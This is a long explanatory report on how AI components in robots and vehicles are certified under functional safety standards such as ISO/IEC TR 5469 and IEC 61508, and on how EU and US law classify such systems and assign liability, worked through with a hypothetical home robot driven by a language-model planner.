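| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that decides automatically | A tool that writes code for the speed monitor |
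| B2 | Helps engineers develop a function that does not decide | A tool that writes code for a fault display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A planner whose mistakes make the safeguards act more often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A recipe assistant on a separate tablet |

The technology class shows whether engineers can use existing functional safety standards to develop and review the AI:

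- Class I: existing standards are enough. A formula that estimates brake wear from two fitted numbers could qualify, because an engineer can read and check both.
- Class II: existing standards cover only part of the problem, but engineers can identify extra methods that cover the rest. A person detector for a well-lit warehouse might qualify.
- Class III: engineers know of no methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

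Parts of one component may fall into different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

A class III component has no known route to acceptance at levels A to C. At level D the class doesn't matter, because engineers apply the existing standards to the protection around the AI. AI at level D can also keep learning while in use, whereas the table in TR 5469 limits levels A to C to learning during development. So a developer who wants a language model to run a home robot and keep learning after it is installed has a strong reason to claim level D.

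A planner doesn't obviously qualify for level D. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and every dangerous command from a planner is a demand. For collisions, a designer can cite the earlier calculation, which showed that more bad commands hardly change the accident rate once a safety function has a per-hour rating for constant demands. The designer also has to show that the planner cannot interfere with the safety function, for instance by running the two on separate computers. With both arguments, level D seems defensible for collisions.

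That calculation does not hold for a safeguard that misses a fixed share of hazards, so a planner paired with one is at level C at best. If the designer also relies on the planner to make few mistakes, the planner is part of the protection and belongs at A1. The same software can therefore have different levels in different robots. For example, a planner that stops for people is an extra precaution if the robot has a rated scanner, but part of the safety function if it does not.

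Safeguards against semantic hazards are the hardest to certify under this scheme. If the safety case relies on a language model to keep metal out of the microwave, the model is at A1 and probably class III, for which TR 5469 has no recommendations. The scheme gives the developer no way to certify that model, although it does allow an uncertified planner above a certified brake.

The German experts raised two objections to the draft scheme, and both apply to the published version. The first is that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole machine is, so a network that stops a toy and one that stops a patient hoist could both be A1. Engineers can partly make up for this by giving the hoist's safety function a higher SIL. The second, which is harder to answer, is that the classes depend on whether an AI technology complies with functional safety standards, but TR 5469 exists because those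 standards do not deal with AI. Two assessors could easily put the same person detector in different classes.

### A claim to level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) claims level D for a system that would monitor ships while they take on compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen becomes flammable at a concentration of 4% in air. If sensors detect that concentration, an emergency shutdown closes the valves. Shutdowns are costly, so the researchers want to warn operators early enough to prevent them.

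The AI first uses seven small neural networks to estimate the size of a leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. It then uses a statistical model to forecast how the gas will spread and estimate the forecast's uncertainty. The display may recommend slower filling or more ventilation, but only an operator can act on these recommendations.

The shutdown system has its own sensors, valves and conventional logic solver, and the design requires it to meet its integrity rating without the AI. It sends copies of its sensor readings to the AI. If data cannot flow back, a fault in the AI cannot block a shutdown. The researchers say they based the level D claim on their interpretation of TR 5469.

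An assessor might disagree, because the AI is supposed to reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, and changing the demand rate is the example given for level C. The disagreement would matter if the developers wanted the AI to keep learning on board. It matters less for the risk of an explosion, because the shutdown system's rating does not depend on the AI preventing any leaks.

This is fortunate, because the forecasts are not accurate enough to rely on. In tests that used the estimated leak size, they were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen, more than half the 4% limit. The data came from experiments and simulations in a 5.8 m channel, not a ship. Flehmig and colleagues accept that data-driven models cannot yet achieve the low failure rates that safety functions need.

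Their design is a fairly easy case because the AI only gives advice. A home robot's planner moves the machine, so its mistakes reach the safeguards without a person approving them first. Requiring a person to approve each action would not necessarily help. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious, unaware that the car is responding to black ice.

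ISO/IEC TS 22440 will succeed TR 5469. On its project page *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN describes Part 1 as setting requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI systems, and for AI tools that help develop safety functions. Engineers will use it alongside existing standards. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Flehmig and colleagues also describe the specification as a committee draft, so developers cannot yet certify anything against a final text.

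### Cars, factory robots and home robots

The car industry has gone furthest in allowing AI in safety-related functions. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the electronics and conventional software around them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that functions with complex sensors, such as cameras, also need ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault.

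A developer using ISO/PAS 8800 for a pedestrian detector would define the range of inputs, such as lighting and weather, and derive the network's requirements from the safety requirements of the whole function. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists weaknesses found during operation as another source of requirements, so the work continues after the car goes on sale. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, the framework also covers data quality and the evidence for an overall safety argument. Developers who follow this method still have to find out how often the network misses people.

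The method works best when the AI has a limited job. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, because a network that turns images directly into driving commands leaves engineers with no separate functions to analyse. Many home robots use the same kind of network to turn images directly into movement commands.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. It prescribes few techniques, but the developer must address a long list of topics, including machine learning, and track measurements in operation that could show an assumption to be wrong. This suits new technology better than a fixed list of methods, but the result depends heavily on whether the assessor notices what the argument has left out.

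ISO 10218:2025, for industrial robots, takes the more traditional approach of setting ratings for individual safety functions under ISO 13849 or its electrical counterpart, IEC 62061. A factory can run an AI planner on top of a rated stop function, but using an AI detector as part of that function raises all the difficulties described above.

ISO 13482 is the standard that best fits the home robot. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, and treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard. A maker can reduce this risk by making the decisions more reliable, but the standard has no method for showing that a language model's decisions are reliable enough. The maker can also limit the harm that a wrong decision can do, which is the purpose of separating the safeguard from the planner. ISO has been preparing a revision that covers service robots more generally.

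### Which changes need a new assessment?

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies a safety-related system. Engineers work out which parts of the original assessment the change affects, then repeat the work from the earliest affected stage. A change to the machine or its use can also require this, even if the safety system stays the same, because the risk assessment covers the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and both may have changed.

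| Change to the home robot | What engineers have to reassess |
|---|---|
| The planner finds shorter routes between rooms | Nothing, if the safety argument does not rely on its routes |
| Developers retrain the person detector that triggers the stop | The detector and the stop function |
| The top speed rises from 1.5 to 2 m/s | The stopping distance, which grows from 0.86 to 1.4 m |
| The planner starts to use an oven | The hazard analysis and everything based on it |
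| A baby in the house learns to crawl | Whether the original assessment covered crawling babies |

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so makes earlier proofs about its behaviour obsolete. A supplier therefore cannot prove a general vision model safe once and expect the proof to hold for every robot maker who adapts it.

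For some conventional software, IEC 61508 lets developers rely instead on a good record in use, under the heading "proven in use". According to Flehmig and colleagues, the developer needs a documented record of the conditions of use, a sufficiently low rate of dangerous failures, and an analysis showing that any differences in the new use will not introduce dangerous errors. Monthly updates to an AI model undermine all of this, because nobody can tell which mistakes are new by comparing the old and new weights.

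The crawling baby is an awkward case because the robot itself hasn't changed. In *ARC-2*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) suggest treating a certificate as a region of approved conditions and continuously measuring how far outside it the robot is operating. Under their proposal, a robot loses some of its permissions if its behaviour drifts, and needs recertification if its surroundings drift, because the original tests no longer represent its environment. For planned software changes, they suggest that the certifier approve a range in advance, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices.

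Approval in advance could save a lot of repeated work, particularly for changes with measurable limits such as speed or load. However, Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure the distance directly, and they propose substitutes, including sensor logs, software versions and task performance. None of these would change if someone in the house were diagnosed with a peanut allergy. Their rule for known failures is easier to apply, because a confirmed dangerous failure simply becomes a compulsory test in the next certification.

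### Contracts between planner and safeguard

Modular certification is meant to avoid reassessing the whole machine after every change. For example, a supplier certifies a laser scanner separately from the robot and lists the conditions under which the certificate holds, such as the mounting height and the maximum delay before the machine responds. The robot maker must meet those conditions but doesn't have to repeat the supplier's tests.

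Engineers can write this as an "assume and guarantee" contract. For the home robot's brakes and the monitor that triggers them, it might be:

- Assume: the robot travels at no more than 1.5 m/s, starts braking within 0.2 s and slows by at least 2 m/s². People approach at no more than 1.6 m/s.
- Guarantee: the robot stops before it reaches anyone whom the scanner detects at least 2.4 m away.

The contract does not mention the planner, so a maker can replace the planner without new calculations as long as the assumptions remain true. The separation is clean only if something other than the planner keeps them true. A rated speed limiter can hold the robot to 1.5 m/s. A heavy load can weaken the braking, so the robot also needs a load limit that the planner cannot override.

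The same reasoning shows when a new part can replace an old one under a contract. The new part must work wherever the old one did, and it must promise at least as much:

old assumptions ⇒ new assumptions

new guarantee ⇒ old guarantee

A new brake that stops the robot faster passes, unless it does so only on dry floors and the old contract also covered wet ones. In that case it fails because it assumes more about the floor than the old contract did.

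Contracts are harder to write for what a neural network perceives. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a contract that requires a simulated car's pedestrian detector to detect any pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A small conventional program checks the detector's output against this rule. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times without giving any warning. The program caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

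In the other two failures, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian a statue. A program can check this in a simulator, where it has data on which objects are pedestrians, but on a real road it would need a second detector to identify them. Adding the rule to the contract defines what the network should do but does not give the monitor a way to enforce it.

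A contract may also depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down. The braking contract above guarantees only that the robot stops in time. For closer encounters, the robot's designers might allow contact and limit the force, assuming that the gripper holds nothing sharp.

### The robot learns to use knives

Suppose the maker of the home robot releases an update that lets it slice vegetables, and only the planner changes. The scanner, the brakes and the force limit on the arm stay the same, and their certificates are still valid for the conditions they list.

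Assume the arm stops when it meets a force of 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. If a gripper pad with an area of 4 cm² presses on someone's hand, the pressure at the limit is:

50 N ÷ 400 mm² = 0.125 N/mm²

A kitchen knife might touch the hand along 20 mm of an edge that is 0.01 mm wide:

50 N ÷ 0.2 mm² = 250 N/mm²

The pressure is 2,000 times higher, so the blade would cut the skin long before the arm reached its force limit. The limit still works as certified but no longer prevents the injury.

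The required performance level (PL) also changes. ISO 13849 has a chart for finding it from the severity of the injury, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid it. If the likely injury changes from a bruise to a severed tendon and the other two answers stay the same, the required level rises by two steps. A function that needed PL b would now need PL d, which cuts the maximum rate of dangerous failures from 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> an hour. Even a force limit that met PL e would not solve the problem, because 50 N is the wrong limit for a blade.

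Other parts of the original assessment no longer hold either. A 20 cm blade extends the robot's reach, so if the monitor measures distance from the gripper, the required 2.4 m becomes 2.6 m. Stopping is also less safe, because someone may walk into the motionless knife, and a gripper that opens when it loses power will drop the knife. The planner can also leave the knife within a child's reach or hand it over blade first, and the scanner and force limit address neither hazard.

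The design still meets the independence condition for clean separation, because no planner failure can disable the brakes or the force limit. It fails the sufficiency condition because those safeguards do not keep the risk from the knife tolerable. The maker therefore has to repeat the hazard analysis before releasing the new planner, so the design also fails the condition of freedom to update.

The maker may not know that the robot has acquired the skill. A robot that can pick up a spoon can probably pick up a knife, and a more capable language model might work out how to slice an onion without being trained to. An owner could also foreseeably ask the current version to clear a table with knives on it, so the original assessment should have covered carrying a knife, even if it did not cover cutting with one.

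A fixed library of skills helps only if it also limits which objects each skill may use. If the library contains "pick up object" and the planner chooses the object, the robot can still pick up a knife after "slice" is removed. To refuse knives, it would need a network that recognises them, and that network would be at level A1.

The maker could avoid loose knives by having the robot use an enclosed food processor with an interlock that cuts power to the blade whenever the lid is open, whatever the planner commands. Engineers would still have to assess the new task once, including who removes and washes the blade. After that, the planner could get better at making soup without changing the assumptions behind the interlock.

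Alternatively, the maker could assess the robot from the start as if it always had a knife in its gripper. Later updates involving ordinary kitchen knives would then need much less new work, at least for collisions. But the robot could no longer rely on gentle contact to keep people safe. Even at 0.3 m/s, it would have to stop whenever somebody came within about 0.84 m. In a small kitchen, it would be stopped most of the time that anyone else was cooking.

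## Where does the law put the line, and who is liable?

The update that lets the home robot slice vegetables leaves the certificates on its scanner and brakes valid. Its maker still has to work out whether the law treats the new planner as part of the robot's safety system, and who pays if someone is cut.

European Union law addresses where the line falls in the most detail. The main product-safety rules in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust. An AI system in a physical product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if one of the product laws listed in the Act requires an outside body to assess the product's conformity.

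### Two routes to becoming a safety component

The EU amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. A component can qualify by either of two routes:

- *Purpose.* It fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.
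- *Failure.* It endangers health, safety or property if it fails or malfunctions, whatever its intended purpose.

Both routes were already in the 2024 text, and the amendment only added an explanation of what a safety function is. According to Recital 7 in the preamble, the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk, so the legislators tied the safety function to the purpose the provider chooses. AI that only assists users, automates a task or adds convenience does not fulfil a safety function.

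A planner that makes tea automates a chore, so its developer can usually avoid the purpose route by not presenting it as protection. Presentation matters because instructions, technical documents and sales material are all evidence of purpose. For Gemini Robotics ER 2, an authority would have to weigh Google's announcement that the planner stops for people against the warning in its model card.

Recital 7 does not exempt the planner from the failure route, because its list of exclusions concerns only the safety function. In any case, the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override the operative text. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the failure route to several systems that nobody designed for safety:

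| AI system | Provider's aim | Possible result of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift door timing and obstacle detection | Efficient operation | Injured passenger | Yes |
| Lane assistance in a car | Better user experience | Collision | Yes |
| Combustion control in a gas appliance | Energy saving | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion | Yes, if the design allows this |
| Heating scheduler | Energy saving | Cold rooms or higher bills | No |
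| Music recommendations in a toy | Entertainment | Nothing dangerous | No |

The Commission interprets "failure" broadly, to include incorrect outputs, late responses and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions. A planner that mistakes a tablet for a sweetener has therefore failed, even if every part of the software ran as its developers intended.

### Does an interlock take the planner out?

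None of the draft's examples has an AI system behind an independent interlock, and its general explanations point in both directions.

Some of them favour taking the interlock into account. The European Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure, and the failure must endanger somebody in the context of the product. The gas appliance in its example counts only if the design lets an AI failure cause a fire or a similar danger. The Commission would look at evidence such as the system's architecture and an analysis of failure modes. For instance, a nonsensical temperature setting endangers nobody if the oven has a working thermal cut-out. On this reading, the failure route is much like the sufficiency condition for clean separation.

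The lane-assistance example favours a stricter reading, because the Commission treats the AI as a safety component even though a driver can normally correct the steering. But the Commission may regard drivers as unreliable safeguards, in which case the example proves little about AI backed by a rated interlock.

The Commission's draft also explains "endangerment" in two ways that can lead to different classifications. It refers to people being put at risk, and the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But the draft also describes endangerment as "an increase in hazard". In the earlier relay calculation, a planner could create 365 times as many hazardous situations while accidents only roughly doubled. An authority that counted hazardous situations would probably call the planner a safety component, while one that calculated the remaining risk might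 not.

Calculating the remaining risk fits the legislators' aim better, because otherwise almost any AI that moves a machine would count as a safety component, however well the machine protected people from it.

The choice between these readings makes little difference for the tea-making robot. Unlike the test for clean separation, the legal definition applies to the component as a whole, so one uncovered hazard is enough to make it a safety component. Even if a rated scanner prevented every collision, the planner would very likely qualify because it could still serve peanuts to someone with an allergy. A planner for a light robot vacuum with a bumper switch is much more likely to fall outside the definition.

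The guidelines were still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The European Commission published them on 19 May, before the legislators amended the definition, so they quote the older wording. Consultation ran until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but the law firm Slaughter and May found no formal timetable in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published in November, still refers to draft guidance. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

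### When does a product need an outside assessment?

A planner that counts as a safety component is high-risk only if its product needs an outside conformity assessment. EU law lets makers of simple, low-risk products do the whole assessment themselves, but an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must take part in assessing other products.

For many products, the maker may do the assessment itself only if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has recognised as a way to meet the law. The European Commission treats these products as needing an outside assessment, even when the maker uses the standards to avoid one. Otherwise a maker could choose its own risk class by deciding whether to follow the standards. The European Parliament and Council add that a high-risk classification does not remove the option of self-assessment. A maker can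 therefore have a high-risk AI system in its product without ever hiring a notified body to assess it.

Law firms describe the draft's extension of the high-risk category differently. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) calls the interpretation of the assessment condition broad and says it will probably include more products than businesses had assumed. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* credits the Commission with resisting pressure for an expansive reading. The two views are compatible because the Commission interprets the assessment condition broadly but stresses that the Act does not extend existing product laws to new products.

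### Separate rules for machinery

The Digital Omnibus also changed which rules apply to AI in machines. Under the original AI Act, a maker of high-risk machinery would have had to comply with both that Act and the EU's machinery law. The amended Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but its detailed requirements no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council can block.

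The main dates are:

- 27 July 2026: the Digital Omnibus entered into force.
- 20 January 2027: the Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive.
- 2 August 2028: the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products apply, and the delegated acts for machinery must apply by then.

From January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, which could take 18 months, a maker can sell new AI-driven machinery under the Machinery Regulation without meeting the high-risk requirements. But the Omnibus also delayed those requirements for other regulated products until August 2028, so the separate rules for machinery are not the only cause of the gap.

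The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the overlap between the two laws and the special nature of machinery. A robot maker already has to assess the hazards of the whole machine. A second procedure for the AI, with its own documents, could duplicate much of that work and might encourage engineers to treat the planner and the robot as separate problems. The delegated acts must also provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

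Missing technical standards are another reason for delay. Harmonised standards would set out in detail how makers can meet the requirements, but the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one as published, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines and were still developing the others. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers may use those written for the AI Act.

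Trade unions objected that the change could weaken protection for workers, who spend the most time near industrial machines. The legal text partly supports this objection. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but they need not reflect employers' duty to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That duty no longer applies directly to machinery, although older EU workplace law still requires employers to consult workers about new technology. How much protection remains will depend mostly on what the Commission writes in the delegated acts.

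### What is a "self-evolving" safety function?

Most machinery makers can assess their own products under the Machinery Regulation. Annex I lists the exceptions. Products in Part A of the annex always need assessment by a notified body. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. They also include machines with such systems built in, but the notified body then has to assess only those systems.

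The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and the term can be read in two ways. The narrow reading covers only software that keeps learning after sale. Under that reading, a robot maker could build in a person detector whose weights stay fixed without involving a notified body. This is the more natural meaning of the words, and another part of the regulation supports it by restricting changes that a machine makes to its own rules while it learns.

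On the broad reading, the term covers any safety function whose behaviour came from machine learning. The preamble lists dependence on data and opacity among its reasons for outside assessment, and a network with fixed weights has both. The narrow reading would also leave the category almost empty, because few engineers would let a safety function keep learning after deployment.

Machine builders have a commercial interest in the narrow reading, and testing organisations have one in the broad reading. Monthly updates don't fit neatly into either reading, because the network changes after sale but its developer makes the changes.

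The dispute matters less for a person detector that a supplier sells separately. Part B of the annex includes protective devices that detect people, whether or not they use AI. The supplier may assess such a device without a notified body only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. Those standards probably would not fully cover a detector based on a neural network, in which case the supplier would need a notified body on either reading.

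This produces an odd result for AI planners. Suppose a robot has a conventional laser scanner and a planner that could mistakenly have it serve peanuts to somebody with an allergy. If the Machinery Regulation applies and the robot is not on the Annex I list, its maker can assess it without an outside body. The planner is then not high-risk, even though its mistake could put somebody in hospital. If the maker replaces the scanner with a learned person detector, the broad reading requires an outside assessment of the detector, but probably not of the planner. The part that protects people therefore gets the closest scrutiny, as it does in functional safety. That works well for collisions but misses hazards for which the robot has no protective part.

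The Machinery Regulation still covers the planner, because it requires that errors in a machine's control logic not lead to hazardous situations, whether or not the AI is high-risk. The maker can meet this requirement with a reliable planner or with an interlock that makes the planner's errors harmless. If the control system is self-evolving and operates with some autonomy, it also must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A general-purpose home robot has no obvious "defined task", so its maker would have to list what it may do. Such a list would resemble the short task list that reduces semantic hazards.

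### Which machines at home are covered?

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. Any product with a Wi-Fi connection counts as radio equipment.

| Product | Main EU safety law | Does its safety need an outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Electric oven without Wi-Fi | Low Voltage Directive | No |
| Robot vacuum or oven with Wi-Fi | Radio Equipment Directive | No |
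| Gas boiler | Gas Appliances Regulation | Yes |
| Robot lawnmower | Machinery Regulation | Only for a self-evolving safety function |
| Tea-making robot with an arm and Wi-Fi | Radio Equipment Directive or Machinery Regulation | Depends on which law applies |

The AI Act does not list the Low Voltage Directive, so AI in the oven that has no Wi-Fi cannot become high-risk by this route. AI that controls combustion in the gas boiler can become high-risk, because gas appliances need an outside assessment.

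The tea-making robot is harder to classify. The Commission's guide to the old Machinery Directive describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as cleaning and cooking, and says the category does not include gardening machines or power tools. A robot that only cooks and cleans could be a household appliance, but one that also repairs shelves or helps people out of bed probably could not.

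The European Commission notes that if the robot is a household appliance with Wi-Fi, its maker can assess its safety itself. But some other requirements for connected devices, including privacy protection, need an outside assessment unless the maker follows harmonised standards. The draft does not make clear whether the robot's planner would be high-risk if the robot needs outside assessment only for how it handles camera images. The Commission expects most AI in smart appliances not to be high-risk because its failure usually causes only inconvenience. It mentions door locks and child locks as possible exceptions, and a planner that can lock someone in the cellar creates the same danger as a faulty lock.

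The General Product Safety Regulation fills gaps for consumer products. According to Legal 500's *The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) In Practice* (2026), a manufacturer must analyse the risks and prepare technical documents before sale, keep a register of complaints, and offer a remedy if it recalls the product. A company that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties. Here, too, the manufacturer must consider the planner's mistakes but does not need an outside body to check its risk analysis.

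### The United States divides by place of use

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act for products that contain AI. Several agencies regulate these products, and their authority depends mainly on what the product is for and where people use it.

| Use of the robot | Federal agency | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Chores at home | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Manufacturer, importer and seller |
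| Work in a restaurant or factory | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Employer |
| Driving on public roads | NHTSA | Vehicle manufacturer |
| Lifting or treating patients | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical device manufacturer |

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does not normally approve products before sale. It relies on voluntary industry standards where they work well enough, and acts mainly after a hazard appears. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours, and the agency can seek a recall. Planning software that causes fires could therefore reach many homes before the CPSC examines it.

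OSHA regulates the employer, not the robot's maker. It has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on guarding dangerous machine parts and cutting power during maintenance. Employers must also protect workers from recognised serious hazards. If a planner update makes a warehouse robot move unpredictably, the warehouse operator has to respond even if another company supplied the update.

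Vehicle manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls, as it did with automated driving software. The states decide who may operate vehicles on their roads, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision in San Francisco. Many federal standards assume a human driver, and in September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to rewrite several of them for vehicles without manual controls.

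Medical devices are the main exception to after-the-fact regulation in the United States, because the FDA reviews many of them before sale. Makers of other machines can update a planner without asking permission, but an agency may later decide that the update was defective. In practice, they still have to assess each new hazard or risk a recall.

### Who pays under EU law?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property.

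The directive treats software as a product, whether the maker installs it or supplies it over a network. The planner's developer can therefore be liable as a manufacturer, although the directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with an interlock meant to stop the blade, the court also considers whether it failed to do so.

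A manufacturer's ability to update a product can extend its liability beyond the sale. Normally, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or authorises someone else to supply them. A robot maker that can update the planner but leaves a known fault in it may therefore be liable for an accident years after the sale.

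AI is hard for an injured person to investigate, so the directive also eases the burden of proof. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company does not. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect is likely.

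A safety certificate helps the maker's defence but does not rule out liability, because people may be entitled to expect more safety than a standard requires. Makers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. A maker would find it hard to use for a planner that puts metal in a microwave, because published benchmarks already test for that mistake.

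The directive does not make users liable, but they may be liable for carelessness under national law. The Commission proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but dropped them in 2025.

### Two cases about driving automation

American courts have already divided responsibility between a machine's maker and the person supervising the machine. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing a young woman standing beside it and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

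The claimants argued that Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed the driver. In August 2025 the jury assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company:

129 × 0.33 + 200 ≈ $243 million

Tesla denied that the car was defective and said it would appeal. A jury's verdict on one crash does not bind other courts, and in 2023 a California jury found for Tesla in another fatal Autopilot case. But *Benavides* shows the risk of relying on a human as the safeguard. Although the driver admitted his mistake, the jury held Tesla partly responsible for a system that made such a mistake easier.

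Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not fall when a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury. On the jury's findings, a victim could seek the full $129 million in compensation from the manufacturer instead of about $43 million. The manufacturer could then try to recover a share from the driver, who may not be able to pay it. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

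After Uber's crash in Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged the operator who was supposed to be watching and not the company, despite Uber's own part in the crash. They had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. An owner who agrees to supervise a home robot might face a similar problem after a serious accident.

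### A planner and a robot from different firms

Suppose one firm makes the home robot, with its brakes, scanner and force limit, and another develops the planner. Under the EU directive, their liability would probably depend on what went wrong:

| Cause of the injury | Robot maker | Planner developer |
|---|---|---|
| The built-in planner puts metal in the microwave | Liable if the robot is defective as a result | Liable if the planner is defective |
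| An update that the robot maker approved introduces the mistake | Liable, even if the robot was safe when sold | Liable if the update made the planner defective |
| The force limit breaks and the arm crushes a hand | Liable for the faulty force limit | Probably not liable, if the planner gave an ordinary command |
| The owner installs a planner that the robot maker never approved | Liable only if the robot itself is defective | Liable if the planner is defective |

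When both firms are liable, the injured person can claim the whole amount from either. If the damages are €300,000 and the planner's developer has gone bankrupt, the robot maker pays the full €300,000. The two firms can agree in advance how to divide the cost, but no contract can reduce what they owe the victim. If both are outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or a company that represents them there.

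The planner developer has a defence that the robot maker lacks, because a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the product maker's instructions. Suppose the developer sells the planner with a clear warning that it makes mistakes and needs independent safeguards around hot oil. If the robot maker lets the robot deep-fry without those safeguards, the developer can argue that the planner was not the defective part. The warning in Gemini Robotics ER 2's model card could support a similar argument, but a general warning would be less convincing if the developer also advertised the planner for cooking.

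A clean separation would therefore tend to concentrate liability on the robot maker. If the maker promises that its safeguards keep people safe whatever the planner commands, an injury is evidence that the promise was false. The maker would have less reason to blame the planner, because the safeguards were supposed to handle dangerous commands. This gives the maker a strong incentive to test the safeguards, but the planner's developer may have less reason to reduce its own errors unless its contract with the maker requires it to share the cost.

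The results for a built-in planner would be broadly similar under American state law. A component supplier is generally liable if its component is defective, or if it was substantially involved in integrating the component and the combination is defective. A developer that tunes its planner for one robot is therefore more exposed to liability than one that sells the same model to everybody. US case law is less settled on whether software alone is a product, so a claim over a planner that the owner downloaded might have to rely on negligence.

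The two firms also need each other's records. After an accident, the planner developer may hold the commands on its servers, while the robot maker holds the data on speed, force and braking. Without both, neither can show whether the planner issued a dangerous command or the safeguard failed. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. This duty is also missing from the list that the delegated acts for machinery must reflect, so robot makers would be wise to put it in their contracts.

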